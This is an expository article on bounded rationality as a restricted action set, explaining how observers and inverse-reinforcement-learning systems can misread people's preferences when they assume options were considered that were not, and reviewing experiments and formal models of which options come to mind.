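# Bounded rationality as a restricted action set: inferring what people want when they never consider most of their options

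## What a person could do and what a person considers

Bounded rationality is the pursuit of goals by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. One common way to model it is to assume that a person chooses well, but only among the few actions that come to her mind. Economists restrict the action set like this when they estimate what consumers want, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do so when they build systems that learn a person's aims by watching what she does.

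Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gave an example in 2018 of what goes wrong when the list of a person's options is too long. He had not patented a cure for cancer the previous night, and the obvious explanation is that he had no idea how. But in a thin sense he could have done it, since a good enough reasoner could probably derive a cure from basic physics and the published biology, and no law of nature kept him from typing out the application. An observer who counts this as one of his options and assumes he is perfectly rational has to find some other reason he didn't take it, perhaps that he wants cancer to continue or that he is so modest he dislikes fame and wealth.

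In *Humans*, a talk on limited minds, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2019) also used cancer to make this point, but from the observer's side. He imagined a machine with far more computing power than people have, trying to infer what they want. The machine would have to understand that people who fail to cure cancer, or to calculate the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, may still care about both.

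Armstrong had heard of curing cancer, but "cure cancer" names an outcome, and he had not thought of any particular sequence of experiments and sentences that would bring it about. A person can badly want an outcome without having in mind any action that leads to it.

### Five reasons for an action not taken

When a person doesn't take an action, she may have been unable to. An observer who wrongly assumes she was able to may conclude that she places a high value on not taking it. Two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, describe this case in an essay on how inferences from behaviour to values fail.

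Sometimes a person doesn't take an action because it never crossed her mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper in front of two packets of peanuts. The cheap one has more peanuts but dull packaging. She notices only the expensive one, because it is flashy, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

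A person may also have considered an action and misjudged it. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. She would have done better to stay at home, but she overrated the trip. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Similarly, a person who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what she wants.

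A person may also consider an option and reject it because of the effort involved, which an observer can mistake for not wanting the result. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. If the observer assumes that Alice is rational apart from random slips, then after six days it is very confident that finishing the paper matters less to her than avoiding the tedium. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate weight on whatever is immediate, never becomes confident of this. Alice thought about working each morning, but the effort seemed too great. Her delay is evidence of how she weighs effort at the moment of choosing, but poor evidence that she does not want the paper done.

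Finally, she may not have wanted what the action would bring. This is the only explanation that makes her inaction direct evidence of dislike. Some of the others still give weaker evidence about her wishes. If the effort or expense deterred her, that limits how much she can have cared. Even a failure to think of the action may be slightly informative if what comes to mind depends partly on what a person has valued before. But none of these other explanations justifies concluding that she would rather the action were not done.

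### Simon's considered alternatives

The second of these explanations has been part of the formal theory of choice for seventy years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the "economic man" of classical theory has complete information about his options, foresees perfectly what each will lead to, and can work out which is best. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", wanted to replace this figure with one whose knowledge and computing capacity a real organism could have. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what a model of rational behaviour needs. The first item is the set of all behaviour alternatives, and the second is the subset that the organism "considers" or "perceives". He then observed that the classical rules for choosing, such as picking the action with the highest expected pay-off, still make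 sense when applied only to the smaller set.

A person may consider only a tiny fraction of the actions available to them. Simon experimented with two middle-game positions in chess and estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions.

Simon also described how the considered set changes. An organism that finds nothing satisfactory among the alternatives it considers may look for more, or it may lower its standards. When satisfactory alternatives are easy to find, the set narrows again. The set therefore depends on both the person and the time, and a patient person working on a hard problem will have a larger one than she had an hour before.

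Simon left the general notion of bounded rationality vague. Griffiths mentions a letter to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in which Simon made clear that he had done this on purpose, to get people thinking about alternatives. A restricted action set is one way to make the notion exact. It is rather generous to the person, because it assumes that she fails only to think of some options and compares the rest without error. Armstrong thinks the device is useful in simple models but not true of human beings.

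A person's *feasible actions* are everything she could physically do, whether or not she thinks of it. Her *considered set* is the feasible actions she thinks of and compares before choosing. Economists often call this the consideration set, and Freedman and her colleagues call it the human's choice set. Impossible actions belong to neither set. The dull packet of peanuts is feasible but unconsidered. Alice's day of work is in her considered set, so the limits of that set don't explain why she left it undone. The same is true of any action a person rejects because she misjudges or dislikes it.

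An action that a person would never think of differs from an impossible one because someone else can bring it to her attention. If someone enters the shop and points at the lower shelf, the shopper can then buy the cheap packet. Pointing can't remove a physical limit, such as how fast she can run. Simon came close to treating the two kinds of limit as the same. He wrote that part of what a modeller treats as the chooser's environment may lie "within the skin", and he listed limits on computation beside limits on running speed as constraints on what the organism can do. Treating them alike is reasonable for predicting the shopper's next purchase.

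### The analyst's short list

The third term is the *assumed set*, the actions that a *learner* believes the person was choosing among. The learner is the AI system or analyst who observes the person's choices and infers preferences from them. Because the assumed set is a belief about the person, it can be wrong. It is also distinct from the set of actions a robot could take itself.

Economists have always worked with assumed sets, often without saying so. Armstrong observed that many economic models feature fully rational agents who choose among a tiny number of goods or lotteries. An agent in such a model can take the apples or the oranges, but can't invent a better fruit, beg for one, befriend the grocer, raise money online or start a revolution. Armstrong had no objection to this as long as the modeller remembers having restricted the options. It is a mistake to conclude that people are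 fully rational because the model fits the data, since the modeller built in a large part of the human limitation by keeping the list of options short.

People also sometimes consider options outside the list they are given. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one alternative promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the alternatives that the problem allowed, and kept trying to invent safer ones. An analyst who assumed that they were weighing only the printed options would have missed the ones they were trying to invent. The peanut robot made the opposite error by including options that the shopper didn't consider.

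### From choices to wants

To infer anything from a choice, the learner needs a model of how wants produce choices. AI researchers and economists use much the same model. In the shopper's case, the *state* is her situation, including what is on the shelves, how much money she has and whether there are nuts at home. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as taking a packet or walking out. Her *policy* is the rule that determines which action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much she wants it. Where choices have later consequences, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward she can expect afterwards, usually discounted for delay.

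*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes observed states and actions and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward function and works out a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the method and its older counterpart in econometrics, describe what they believe to be its largest published application. A team working with Google Maps data inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on those preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. However, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that the person has an accurate and complete picture of the task. Under that assumption, a driver who has never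 heard of a back road appears to have rejected it.

People are also inconsistent, so the learner needs to allow for some scatter. The usual device is the *Boltzmann choice model*, which machine-learning researchers know as softmax and economists as multinomial logit:

$$P(a \mid s, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(s,a))}{\sum_{a' \in C} \exp(\beta\, v(s,a'))}$$

Here *v(s,a)* is the value of action *a* in state *s*, and *C* is the set of actions she is choosing among. She is more likely to choose better actions, but she sometimes chooses worse ones. When β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action in *C*. Researchers disagree about what this randomness represents. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians usually attribute it to things the person knows and the analyst does not, so that she never errs, while one well-known form of inverse reinforcement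 learning treats it as error. On either reading, the standard version sums over every feasible action and gives each some chance of being chosen, so it cannot represent her failing to think of one.

The choice of *C* can greatly change what the learner infers. Suppose the learner is undecided between two accounts of the shopper. If she is thrifty, the cheap packet is worth 3 to her and the flashy one 2. If she loves packaging, these values are reversed. Leaving without nuts is worth 0 either way, and β is 1. She buys the flashy packet. If the learner's assumed set contains both packets and the option of leaving, it calculates that a thrifty shopper would do this 26 per cent of the time and a packaging-lover 71 per cent. Starting from even odds, it becomes 73 per cent confident that she loves packaging. If the assumed set contains only what she considered, the flashy packet and leaving, the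 probabilities are 88 and 95 per cent, and the learner's confidence rises only from 50 to 52 per cent, which is correct because she never considered the cheap packet.

More data makes the first learner less accurate. If the shopper overlooks the cheap packet on five visits in a row, the probability it assigns to her loving packaging rises above 99 per cent. Assuming that she makes fewer mistakes also makes the learner less accurate. With β set to 2, that probability reaches 88 per cent after a single purchase.

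Rearranging the formula shows why. β times the difference in value between two actions equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and Rawat and Rust describe estimators that use this relationship to recover differences in value from observed choices. If a person never takes an action because it never occurs to her, its observed frequency stays at zero as the record of her behaviour grows, and its estimated value falls without limit unless something else constrains it from below. A learner that observed Armstrong every night of his life and counted the patent among his options would therefore infer with certainty that he abhorred the idea.

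Shortening the assumed set fixes this only if the learner removes the options the person never considered, and the record of behaviour does not show which those are. Freedman and colleagues note that when a person demonstrates a task to a robot, the robot knows which demonstration she gave but has to assume which others she could have given. The resulting error, they write, is that the robot takes her to have "considered and rejected" options that she never considered. The learner therefore has to infer what the person wants from her observed choices without treating the actions she never considered as ones she rejected.

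## Predicting which actions come to mind

To leave out the options a person never thought of, a learner has to guess which ones she did think of. Psychologists call the ease with which a thought comes to mind its *accessibility*. Kahneman (2003), in *A perspective on judgment and choice*, used accessibility to explain many of the biases he and Amos Tversky had found in people's judgments. The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, who proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. This often works, because common things tend to be easy to think of, but other factors also affect how easily examples come to mind, so people's estimates can be wrong.

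To predict which actions come to mind, a modeller has to tie accessibility to something that can be measured before the person chooses. Otherwise, saying that the flashy packet of peanuts was more accessible to the shopper only restates that she thought of it. Researchers have tried predicting accessibility from how good an action has been in the past, how often the person has taken it, how closely it fits her idea of the category, and how strongly she associates it with the problem at hand.

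### Past value first, present value second

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, describe Sally, a psychology student who is deciding where to eat lunch. She likes Mexican food, dislikes long walks and is dangerously allergic to walnuts. Checking every option against all of this would be ideal but would take too long, because there may be hundreds of restaurants within walking distance, and she could also grow her own crops, catch a wild animal or steal from the communal fridge. Phillips and his co-authors suggest that she thinks of a few options that have been good before and then works out which of them is best today.

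Their model gives each option two numbers. Its *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good it has usually been. Sally can look this up without effort, but it ignores today's circumstances. Its present value is how good it would be now, which takes effort to work out. In the first step, Sally draws *K* options from the *N* feasible ones. The chance that a single draw from the full list picks option *i* is

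$$P(\text{draw } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_1 Q^{p}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\beta_1 Q^{p}_j)}$$

where *Q*ᵖ is cached value and β₁ controls how strongly the draw favours options that have been good. She never draws the same option twice. If she draws more than one, an option's *consideration probability*, its chance of entering the considered set at all, is therefore higher than this figure. In the second step she works out the present value *Q*ᶜ of each option in her considered set *C* and chooses among them by the Boltzmann choice model:

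$$P(\text{choose } i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta_2 Q^{c}_i)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(\beta_2 Q^{c}_j)}$$

Suppose β₁ is 1 and Sally knows four places, with cached values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If she thinks of two places each day, she will think of her favourite 93 per cent of the time and the lowest-ranked place 10 per cent of the time. If the lowest-ranked place opens a counter in her building and becomes easily the best choice, she will still not think of it nine days in ten.

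Phillips and colleagues simulated agents who chose among 1,000 options after considering ten, selected for their past value. When past and present value correlated at 0.75, these agents earned almost twice as much as agents who relied on past value alone, and nearly as much as agents who evaluated all 1,000. When the correlation was low, the agents who considered ten options did poorly.

In that simulation, thinking took no time. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, gave their agents 1,025 units of time for thinking and acting. Computing an action's present value took 1 unit and performing an action took 25. An agent who evaluated all 1,000 actions could therefore act only once, while an agent who relied on cached values could act 41 times. When cached and present value were imperfectly correlated, agents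 earned most by considering between 2 and 12 actions. When the correlation was perfect, they earned most by acting on cached value alone.

These numbers depend on how long the actions take and how many there are. If actions were quick to perform, pure habit sometimes worked best, and if there were only 20 slow actions to choose from, evaluating them all was nearly as good as considering a few. Morris and his co-authors also set aside decisions that a person makes once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college. The simulation explains why choosing dinner from a short list of past successes could be sensible, but it doesn't test whether people do this.

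### Dinner after dental surgery

The account is hard to test because past and present value usually agree. Someone may think of pasta because she has always liked it or because it would be good tonight. Morris and colleagues therefore asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to say what they would cook. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how good it would be that night. Among the 185 people in the analysis, the two ratings were almost unrelated.

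People mostly thought of foods they generally liked. Of the foods they thought of, 66 per cent were above the midpoint of the scale for general value and 13 per cent were below it. For value that night, only 49 per cent were above the midpoint and 33 per cent were below. When people chose from their lists, however, they based their choices on the circumstances. Of the chosen foods, 85 per cent were above the midpoint for value that night, and general liking made no clear difference. For example, a person thinks of steak because she likes it, then rejects it because of her teeth. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 90 other people to cook for a friend with similar restrictions.

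The weakness of these experiments is that nobody knows which foods the participants didn't think of. To estimate consideration probabilities, Morris and his co-authors had to assume that the foods people know are evenly split between those they like more than average and those they like less. If a person likes most of the foods she knows, she could produce a list like this by recalling foods at random. Well-liked foods are also likely to be more familiar and easier to cook, and either property could bring them to mind. The researchers acknowledged both problems and designed other experiments to address them.

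### Twelve months and fourteen nouns

In these experiments, the options were the twelve months of the year. The researchers randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points, which participants learned by making 132 choices between pairs of months. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The points were irrelevant to this task, and participants were told this in the instructions. Afterwards, they reported which months had come to mind.

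Months with more points came to mind more often. The points were random, so they must have caused the difference, but the effect was small. In the first version, with 324 people, each extra point raised the odds of thinking of a month by about 3 per cent, so the odds for the twelve-point month were roughly 1.4 times those for the one-point month. A preregistered repeat found a slightly weaker effect. Once a month had come to mind, its points did not detectably affect whether the person chose it.

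The worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones, which suggests that people remember extremes. To separate value from extremity, Morris and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,787 people, half of whom learned losses instead of gains. If people recall whatever is furthest from zero, the biggest losses should have come to mind most. They did not, but the smallest losses had no clear advantage either. Value and extremity may have cancelled each other out, or perhaps only past gains bring an action to mind. It is therefore unclear how readily people think of an action they know only as the least bad of several.

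People also seem unable to turn the tendency off. When Morris and colleagues asked participants to name the dinner they would *least* want, foods they liked still came to mind. This happened more than six times as often as disliked foods came to mind during a search for the best dinner. A version with months gave a similar result, but only one of its two rounds of data was significant on its own, and the researchers call the result preliminary. Across all nine experiments, they analysed data from 3,972 of the more than 5,700 people they recruited.

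The experiments with months suggest that an action's failure to come to mind is only weak evidence that the person values it little. If a one-point month comes to mind a third of the time, a twelve-point month would come to mind about 42 per cent of the time. A learner that initially considers the two values equally likely, and sees that the person didn't think of the month, should become only 53 per cent confident in the lower one.

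The 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues also found a modest effect, with a different method. Participants learned point values for fourteen common nouns, half of them worth very little and half worth a lot. They then answered eight unrelated questions, such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters. The researchers did not ask what had come to mind. They fitted several models to the choices of 205 people and compared the fits. The model that won replaced cached value in the first formula with a mixture:

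$$w\,Q^{\text{past}}_i + (1-w)\,Q^{\text{present}}_i$$

The weight on past value, *w*, averaged 0.17 and was below 0.1 for about half the participants. The rest of the weight fell on present value, even though participants had not yet worked that out. Phillips and his co-authors suggest that people used a rough cue, such as word length when they were looking for vertical lines. They limited each person's model to the words she could later recall, to make sure that people had not simply forgotten the low-value words. However, they inferred *w* from choices by assuming that people considered only two to four words, so the estimate also depends on that assumption.

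Past value appears to matter much more for dinners than for words and months. This may be because people have years of experience with food but had only one session with the points, or because the dinner results partly reflect familiarity and other influences that assigning points at random removes. The experiments don't settle which. Either way, a model that predicted the considered set from past value alone would have done badly for about half the people in the word experiment.

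Phillips and colleagues also asked participants whether it had been possible to choose each word in the learning stage. Every word had been possible, but participants who had to answer quickly tended to call low-value words impossible, while those who had time to think did not. So people who answer in a hurry may leave out feasible actions when asked what they could have done.

### Repetition

A person may think of an action because she has often done it, whether or not it went well. Morris and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like habitual action may be habitual thinking. Someone who orders the same dish every week may compare it with other dishes each time, but only with the same few that always come to mind.

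Two studies tested repetition against value. In another version of the dental-surgery study, 105 people also rated how often they ate each food. How much they liked a food in general predicted whether it came to mind nearly three times as strongly as how often they ate it. In an experiment with months, participants chose some months about 13 times and others of equal value about 6 times. The frequently chosen months did not come to mind significantly more often, but the test was not very sensitive. Its margin of error includes an increase of about 40 per cent in the odds of a month coming to mind, which is as large as the effect of a month being worth twelve points instead of one.

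Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020), in *What Comes to Mind? A Mix of What's Likely and What's Good*, found that what is common plays a larger role. They asked people for the first quantity that came to mind for everyday activities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. The answers fell between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In a second experiment, they taught participants about an invented hobby called "flubbing", and varied how long people spent on it and how good it was to spend that long. What came to mind resembled the product of the two distributions. If so, an amount has to be both fairly common and fairly good to come to mind, because a very low value for either makes the product low. Participants were naming quantities, and "good" meant what people ought to do, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding about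 dinners. A modeller can also combine the two findings by adding the logarithm of an action's frequency to the exponent in the first formula, which multiplies the action's weight by that frequency.

Past value and frequency can't explain how a person thinks of something she has never done. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, a 2025 paper on how children and adults come up with questions, says that people reuse possibilities they have considered before and recombine them into new ones. A model of the considered set that relies on cached values needs a rule for these new combinations, because the person has no past results to base a value on.

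Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, offer a reason why generally good actions come to mind even when the situation calls for something else. Besides thinking of actions, a person has to remember which of them suits which situation. They measure this burden by how much knowing the situation helps an observer predict her action, which is zero if she does the same thing everywhere. Someone with little capacity to tailor her behaviour will do much the same in many situations, so she is better off thinking of actions that work in most of them. In their model, the best policy for such a person favours actions she takes often, and this bias grows as her capacity shrinks. They also cite evidence that people's responses in different situations become more alike under mental strain. A learner watching a tired or distracted person could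 mistake this similarity for indifference to her circumstances.

### What belongs to the category

When asked to think of a crime, most people probably think of murder before jaywalking, even though murder is worse. In *What comes to mind?*, Mills and Phillips (2022) use this example to argue that the influence of value on what comes to mind may be a special case of something broader. They propose that people search a category along the features that matter most to how they think about it. For dinners, these features may be closely tied to how good the food is, while for zoo animals they include how striking the animal is.

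Mills and Phillips had 123 people list members of seven categories, such as jobs, vegetables and zoo animals. Other participants compared pairs of members, which gave the researchers a set of features, and rated how well each feature described each member. For each feature, the researchers measured how well it predicted which members came to mind and, separately, how easily people could list members that had it. People can quickly list striking animals, for example, but not animals with large feet for their body size. Features that made listing easier were also better predictors of what came to mind. The correlation was 0.61 across the seven categories, ranging from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

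These participants were only listing things, but Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which people had to make a decision. They imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. According to the magazine, people still thought of the options most relevant to the category, even when these did not suit the situation. But large, striking animals are also the ones that many visitors like best, so the scenario alone does not distinguish relevance from cached value. For many everyday choices, a modeller would predict much the same considered set from either one. The predictions differ for categories such as crimes, where the most prominent members are among the worst.

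### Recall and the missing menu

*Retrieval-constrained valuation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied memory without assuming that value determines what people recall. It asked 2,811 people to choose something from one of six categories, including fruit, running shoes and fast-food chains. Some saw a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others had to name an item themselves. People without a menu were more likely to choose things that are easy to recall, such as McDonald's, apples and salmon. To measure ease of recall separately from choice, the researchers asked another 256 people to list as many members of a category as they could in a minute or less.

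They then combined recall and preference in one formula:

$$P(i) \propto \sum_{m} P(\text{recall } m)\,P(\text{choose } i \mid m)$$

Here *m* stands for each possible set of recalled items. They used data from the people who made lists to estimate the chance of recalling each set, and data from the people who saw menus to estimate the chance of choosing each item. They then predicted what people without a menu would choose, without fitting anything to data from that group. On average, these predictions accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in how popular the items were, compared with 69 per cent for preferences alone and 53 per cent for recall alone. Predictions that assumed people take the first thing they recall were much less accurate.

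An option's popularity without a menu depends on both how often people recall it and whether they prefer it to the other options they recall. People recalled Adidas almost as often as Nike, but only Nike became much more popular when people chose without a menu. People who think of both brands usually choose Nike, and people without a menu rarely forget it. In the same data, people often failed to recall options they valued highly, like the shopper who overlooked the cheap peanuts.

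This is the most accurate prediction in this literature, but it applies to groups. It gives the number of people who will pick Nike, not the brands a particular person thought of. It also relies on everyone knowing roughly the same items under the same names. Zhang and his co-authors doubt that their model would handle an open-ended category such as "make dinner", or options that a person has to invent by combining ideas. In all six categories, people tended to recall the more valued items more easily, so the results do not show that value is irrelevant to recall.

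*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), an economic theory paper, describes how recalling one option can lead a person to think of others. In its model, each option has a fixed chance of catching her attention. Whatever she notices brings to mind the options she associates with it, and these bring to mind others. In one example, she notices two options and ends up considering six. If people think like this, they consider options in clusters, and evidence that a person thought of one option makes it more likely that she also thought of those associated with it.

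### When the first ideas are poor

The two-step account assumes that the number of options a person considers is fixed in advance. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, tested whether people instead keep looking until an option satisfies them, as Simon described. If the number is fixed and a person thinks of the most promising options first, the last one she considers will tend to be the worst, whereas if she stops when she is satisfied, it will tend to be the best.

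Nelle and Cushman reanalysed data from the experiments with months and ran a new experiment, in which people memorised 13 nouns and then named the one whose third letter was closest to one end of the alphabet. In both the old and new data, people were more likely to stop searching after thinking of a good word. In the new experiment, each letter closer to the target end of the alphabet raised the chance of stopping by about 6 per cent.

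How many options a person considers depends partly on how good those options are. Earlier researchers had noticed that people who consider only one option tend to have a good one, and took this as support for the rule "take the first thing that comes to mind". Nelle and Cushman point out that the same pattern appears if people stop because their first idea is good. A learner that knows how many options a person considered can use this to infer their preferences. Someone who thought of one restaurant and booked it probably liked it, while someone who went through six was probably unhappy with the first few.

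### What people can report

Much of the evidence about considered sets comes from asking people afterwards what they had thought of. Morris and colleagues preferred this to having people list their thoughts during the decision, because listing them could have changed the decision. They checked the method in a pilot study of 599 people, who had between 5 and 25 seconds to choose any dinner they liked. People reported an average of 3.7 foods, and those with the longest time reported about 0.7 more than those with the shortest. In the main experiments they typically reported between two and four options, in line with earlier research on consumers. Since the number of reported options rose with time, as expected, the reports are probably good enough for comparing groups.

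People's reports of which options they considered are less reliable for individuals. In Nelle and Cushman's new experiment, 25 of the 195 people who had understood the task left their final answer off the list of words they had considered. That word must have come to mind, so their lists were incomplete. This check can't detect missing options that people rejected, and they may well forget options they dismissed in a fraction of a second.

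How researchers ask people what came to mind also matters. The experiments with months showed people every month and asked for a yes or no, which helps them remember but makes it easy to say yes to a month they never thought of. The food experiments gave people blanks to fill in, which makes them more likely to forget options. The order of a list is hard to interpret. In the data that Nelle and Cushman reanalysed, 14 per cent of people reported the months in strict calendar order, which may be the order in which the months came to mind or only the order in which people reported them. People rated the foods after choosing, so some may have rated their choice highly because they had chosen it.

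Another method is to record people's ideas before they choose. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026), people repeatedly produced possible outcomes of two gambles before choosing between them. This gives an ordered record that does not rely on memory. However, the record covers the outcomes of two given options, not the options themselves, and producing ideas aloud may make people think of ones they would otherwise have missed.

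The two kinds of error in these reports have different consequences for a learner. If a person says she considered an option but didn't choose it, the learner has fairly good grounds for treating it as rejected. If she doesn't mention an option, she may have forgotten rejecting it, so the learner should still allow some chance that she considered it.

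## Choosing a formal model of the restriction

Even if a learner knows roughly which actions come to mind, it still needs a formula for how likely the person is to choose each one. Modellers have mainly built this formula in four ways: they fix the considered set, let it vary at random, replace it with a prior that favours some actions over others, or let the person spend effort looking for more actions. Formulas that predict the same behaviour can imply very different things about what the person wants.

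### A fixed list

The simplest method is to write down a considered set *C* and apply the Boltzmann choice model within it:

$$P(a \mid C) \propto \exp(\beta\, v(a)) \ \text{ if } a \in C, \qquad P(a \mid C) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the model is a fixed list of the actions a person considers, anyone who doubts it can read the list and see what is missing. A fixed list also suits a person who doesn't suspect that she is overlooking anything. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that a modeller can ignore the actions a decision maker is unaware of if she is also unaware that she is unaware.

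The model fails when the person does something that isn't on the list. Suppose a robot believes the shopper is only considering whether to buy the flashy packet of peanuts or leave, but she asks the shopkeeper for loose peanuts from the back room. Her request had zero probability under every reward function, so the robot can't use it to infer which one she has.

This is close to Armstrong's objection. He called action-set restriction common, useful and wrong. He argued that people usually have a few obvious actions and many more that they might think of with some effort, and that they occasionally do something completely unexpected. In his view, they don't behave as if they had a set of some fixed size and could consider every action in it equally easily.

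One commenter on his essay was more optimistic, arguing that the set describes which actions a person is considering, not which ones are physically possible, and that it is a vital part of bounded rationality even though someone still has to explain its limits. According to another reply, the set could change over time, and one of its actions could be to try to think of more actions, though modelling how people discover actions would be "a pretty daunting task". A further commenter recommended information-theoretic bounded rationality, which uses a prior instead of a set.

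Armstrong's objection and the replies are mostly compatible. He objects to treating the actions a person has in mind as a permanent fact about her, and nothing he wrote rules out that she has some particular actions in mind when she chooses.

### A set that varies at random

A modeller who doesn't know which actions the person considered can average over the possibilities. If π(*C*) is the chance that her considered set is *C*, then

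$$P(a) = \sum_{C \ni a} \pi(C)\, P(a \mid C)$$

where the sum covers every set that contains *a*. The restaurant model of Phillips and his co-authors has this form, and so does the recall formula that predicted which brands people would name without a menu. The same formula can describe one person whose thoughts vary from day to day or a population of people who notice different things.

Twenty actions can form more than a million possible sets, too many for any realistic record of choices to determine a separate probability for each. Modellers therefore need a rule that generates π(*C*) from fewer numbers. In Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's model, each option enters the set independently with its own fixed chance, so twenty options need only twenty numbers. But options are not independent if thinking of one leads a person to think of another. A more flexible rule, logit attention, gives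 each possible set a weight. The chance that a person considers a particular set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets she could form from the menu. This allows for options that people tend to notice together, or that make each other less likely to be noticed.

*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tested these rules in an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. The researchers showed people every possible menu of the options, and each menu included a default that was worse than the alternatives but took no effort to understand. To find out what the other options were worth, participants had to solve a small mental task, which the researchers made hard, medium or easy. They compared the rules with the standard random utility model, in which people have different preferences but each picks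 her favourite from everything on the menu.

When the researchers pooled the three levels of difficulty, the data ruled out random utility but not logit attention with varied preferences. The data were consistent with the simpler rule of independent consideration only when the options were hardest to understand. Failing to reject a model does not confirm it, especially when the model, like logit attention, is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

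The experiment also showed that a model can fit people's choices and still imply the wrong preferences. Random utility fitted the choices well at both high and low difficulty, but it had to assume different preferences for each, although the options differed only in how much effort they took to understand. With logit attention, one set of preferences was consistent with the data at every level, and only the sets of options people considered changed. The researchers estimated that up to 24 per cent of people chose something worse than their favourite at high difficulty because they had not considered every option, compared with 4 per cent at low difficulty.

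### A prior over actions

Information-theoretic bounded rationality has no considered set. It starts from a prior, *p*₀, which gives the probability that the person would take each action if she did no thinking about the situation. Thinking moves her away from the prior, towards better actions, but the further she moves the more it costs her. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, has her pick the choice probabilities *p* that maximise

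$$\sum_a p(a)\, v(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the value she can expect. The second is the relative entropy between *p* and *p*₀, a measure of how far she has moved from the prior, and 1/β is the price she pays for each unit of it. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that

$$v(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right) = \lambda$$

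for every action, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a) \exp(\beta\, v(a))}{\sum_{a'} p_0(a') \exp(\beta\, v(a'))}$$

She acts from pure habit when β is close to zero and takes the best action when β is very large, as long as that action's prior is above zero. Spreading the prior evenly over a set *C* and giving every other action a prior of zero recovers the fixed list. In the theory, however, every action normally has a positive prior, so unusual actions are always possible, which answers Armstrong's complaint about unexpected behaviour.

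In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe a way of choosing that produces this formula without evaluating every option. The agent draws an option at random from the prior and is more likely to accept it the better it is. If she rejects it, she draws another. They simulated an agent choosing among a million options. Each extra bit of searching improved the result by less than the one before, and the number of options made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad ones stayed the same. A person with an enormous number of feasible actions could therefore choose reasonably well after inspecting very few.

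The random-set model and the prior model treat excellent actions that rarely come to mind in opposite ways, although such actions have a low consideration probability in the first and a low prior in the second. Suppose there are two actions, a familiar one and a better one. In the random-set model, the person always considers the familiar action and considers the better one 10 per cent of the time. In the prior model, the better action has a prior of 0.1 and the familiar one 0.9. The table shows how often the person takes the better action under each model as that action's advantage grows.

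| β times the advantage in value | Random considered set | Prior over actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | over 99.9% |

If the set of actions a person considers is random, she can't take an action more often than she thinks of it. If she thinks of it 10 per cent of the time, she takes it at most 10 per cent of the time, however good it is. A low prior on the action sets no such limit, because a large enough advantage will outweigh it.

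Ortega and his co-authors' search procedure explains the gap. Suppose the person can draw the same action more than once, and always accepts the better one. When β times the advantage is 5, she accepts the familiar action less than 1 per cent of the times she draws it, so she keeps drawing until the better action turns up, which takes about nine draws on average. The prior model describes this kind of search. In the random-set model, she has to choose from whatever came to mind, even if the better action did not.

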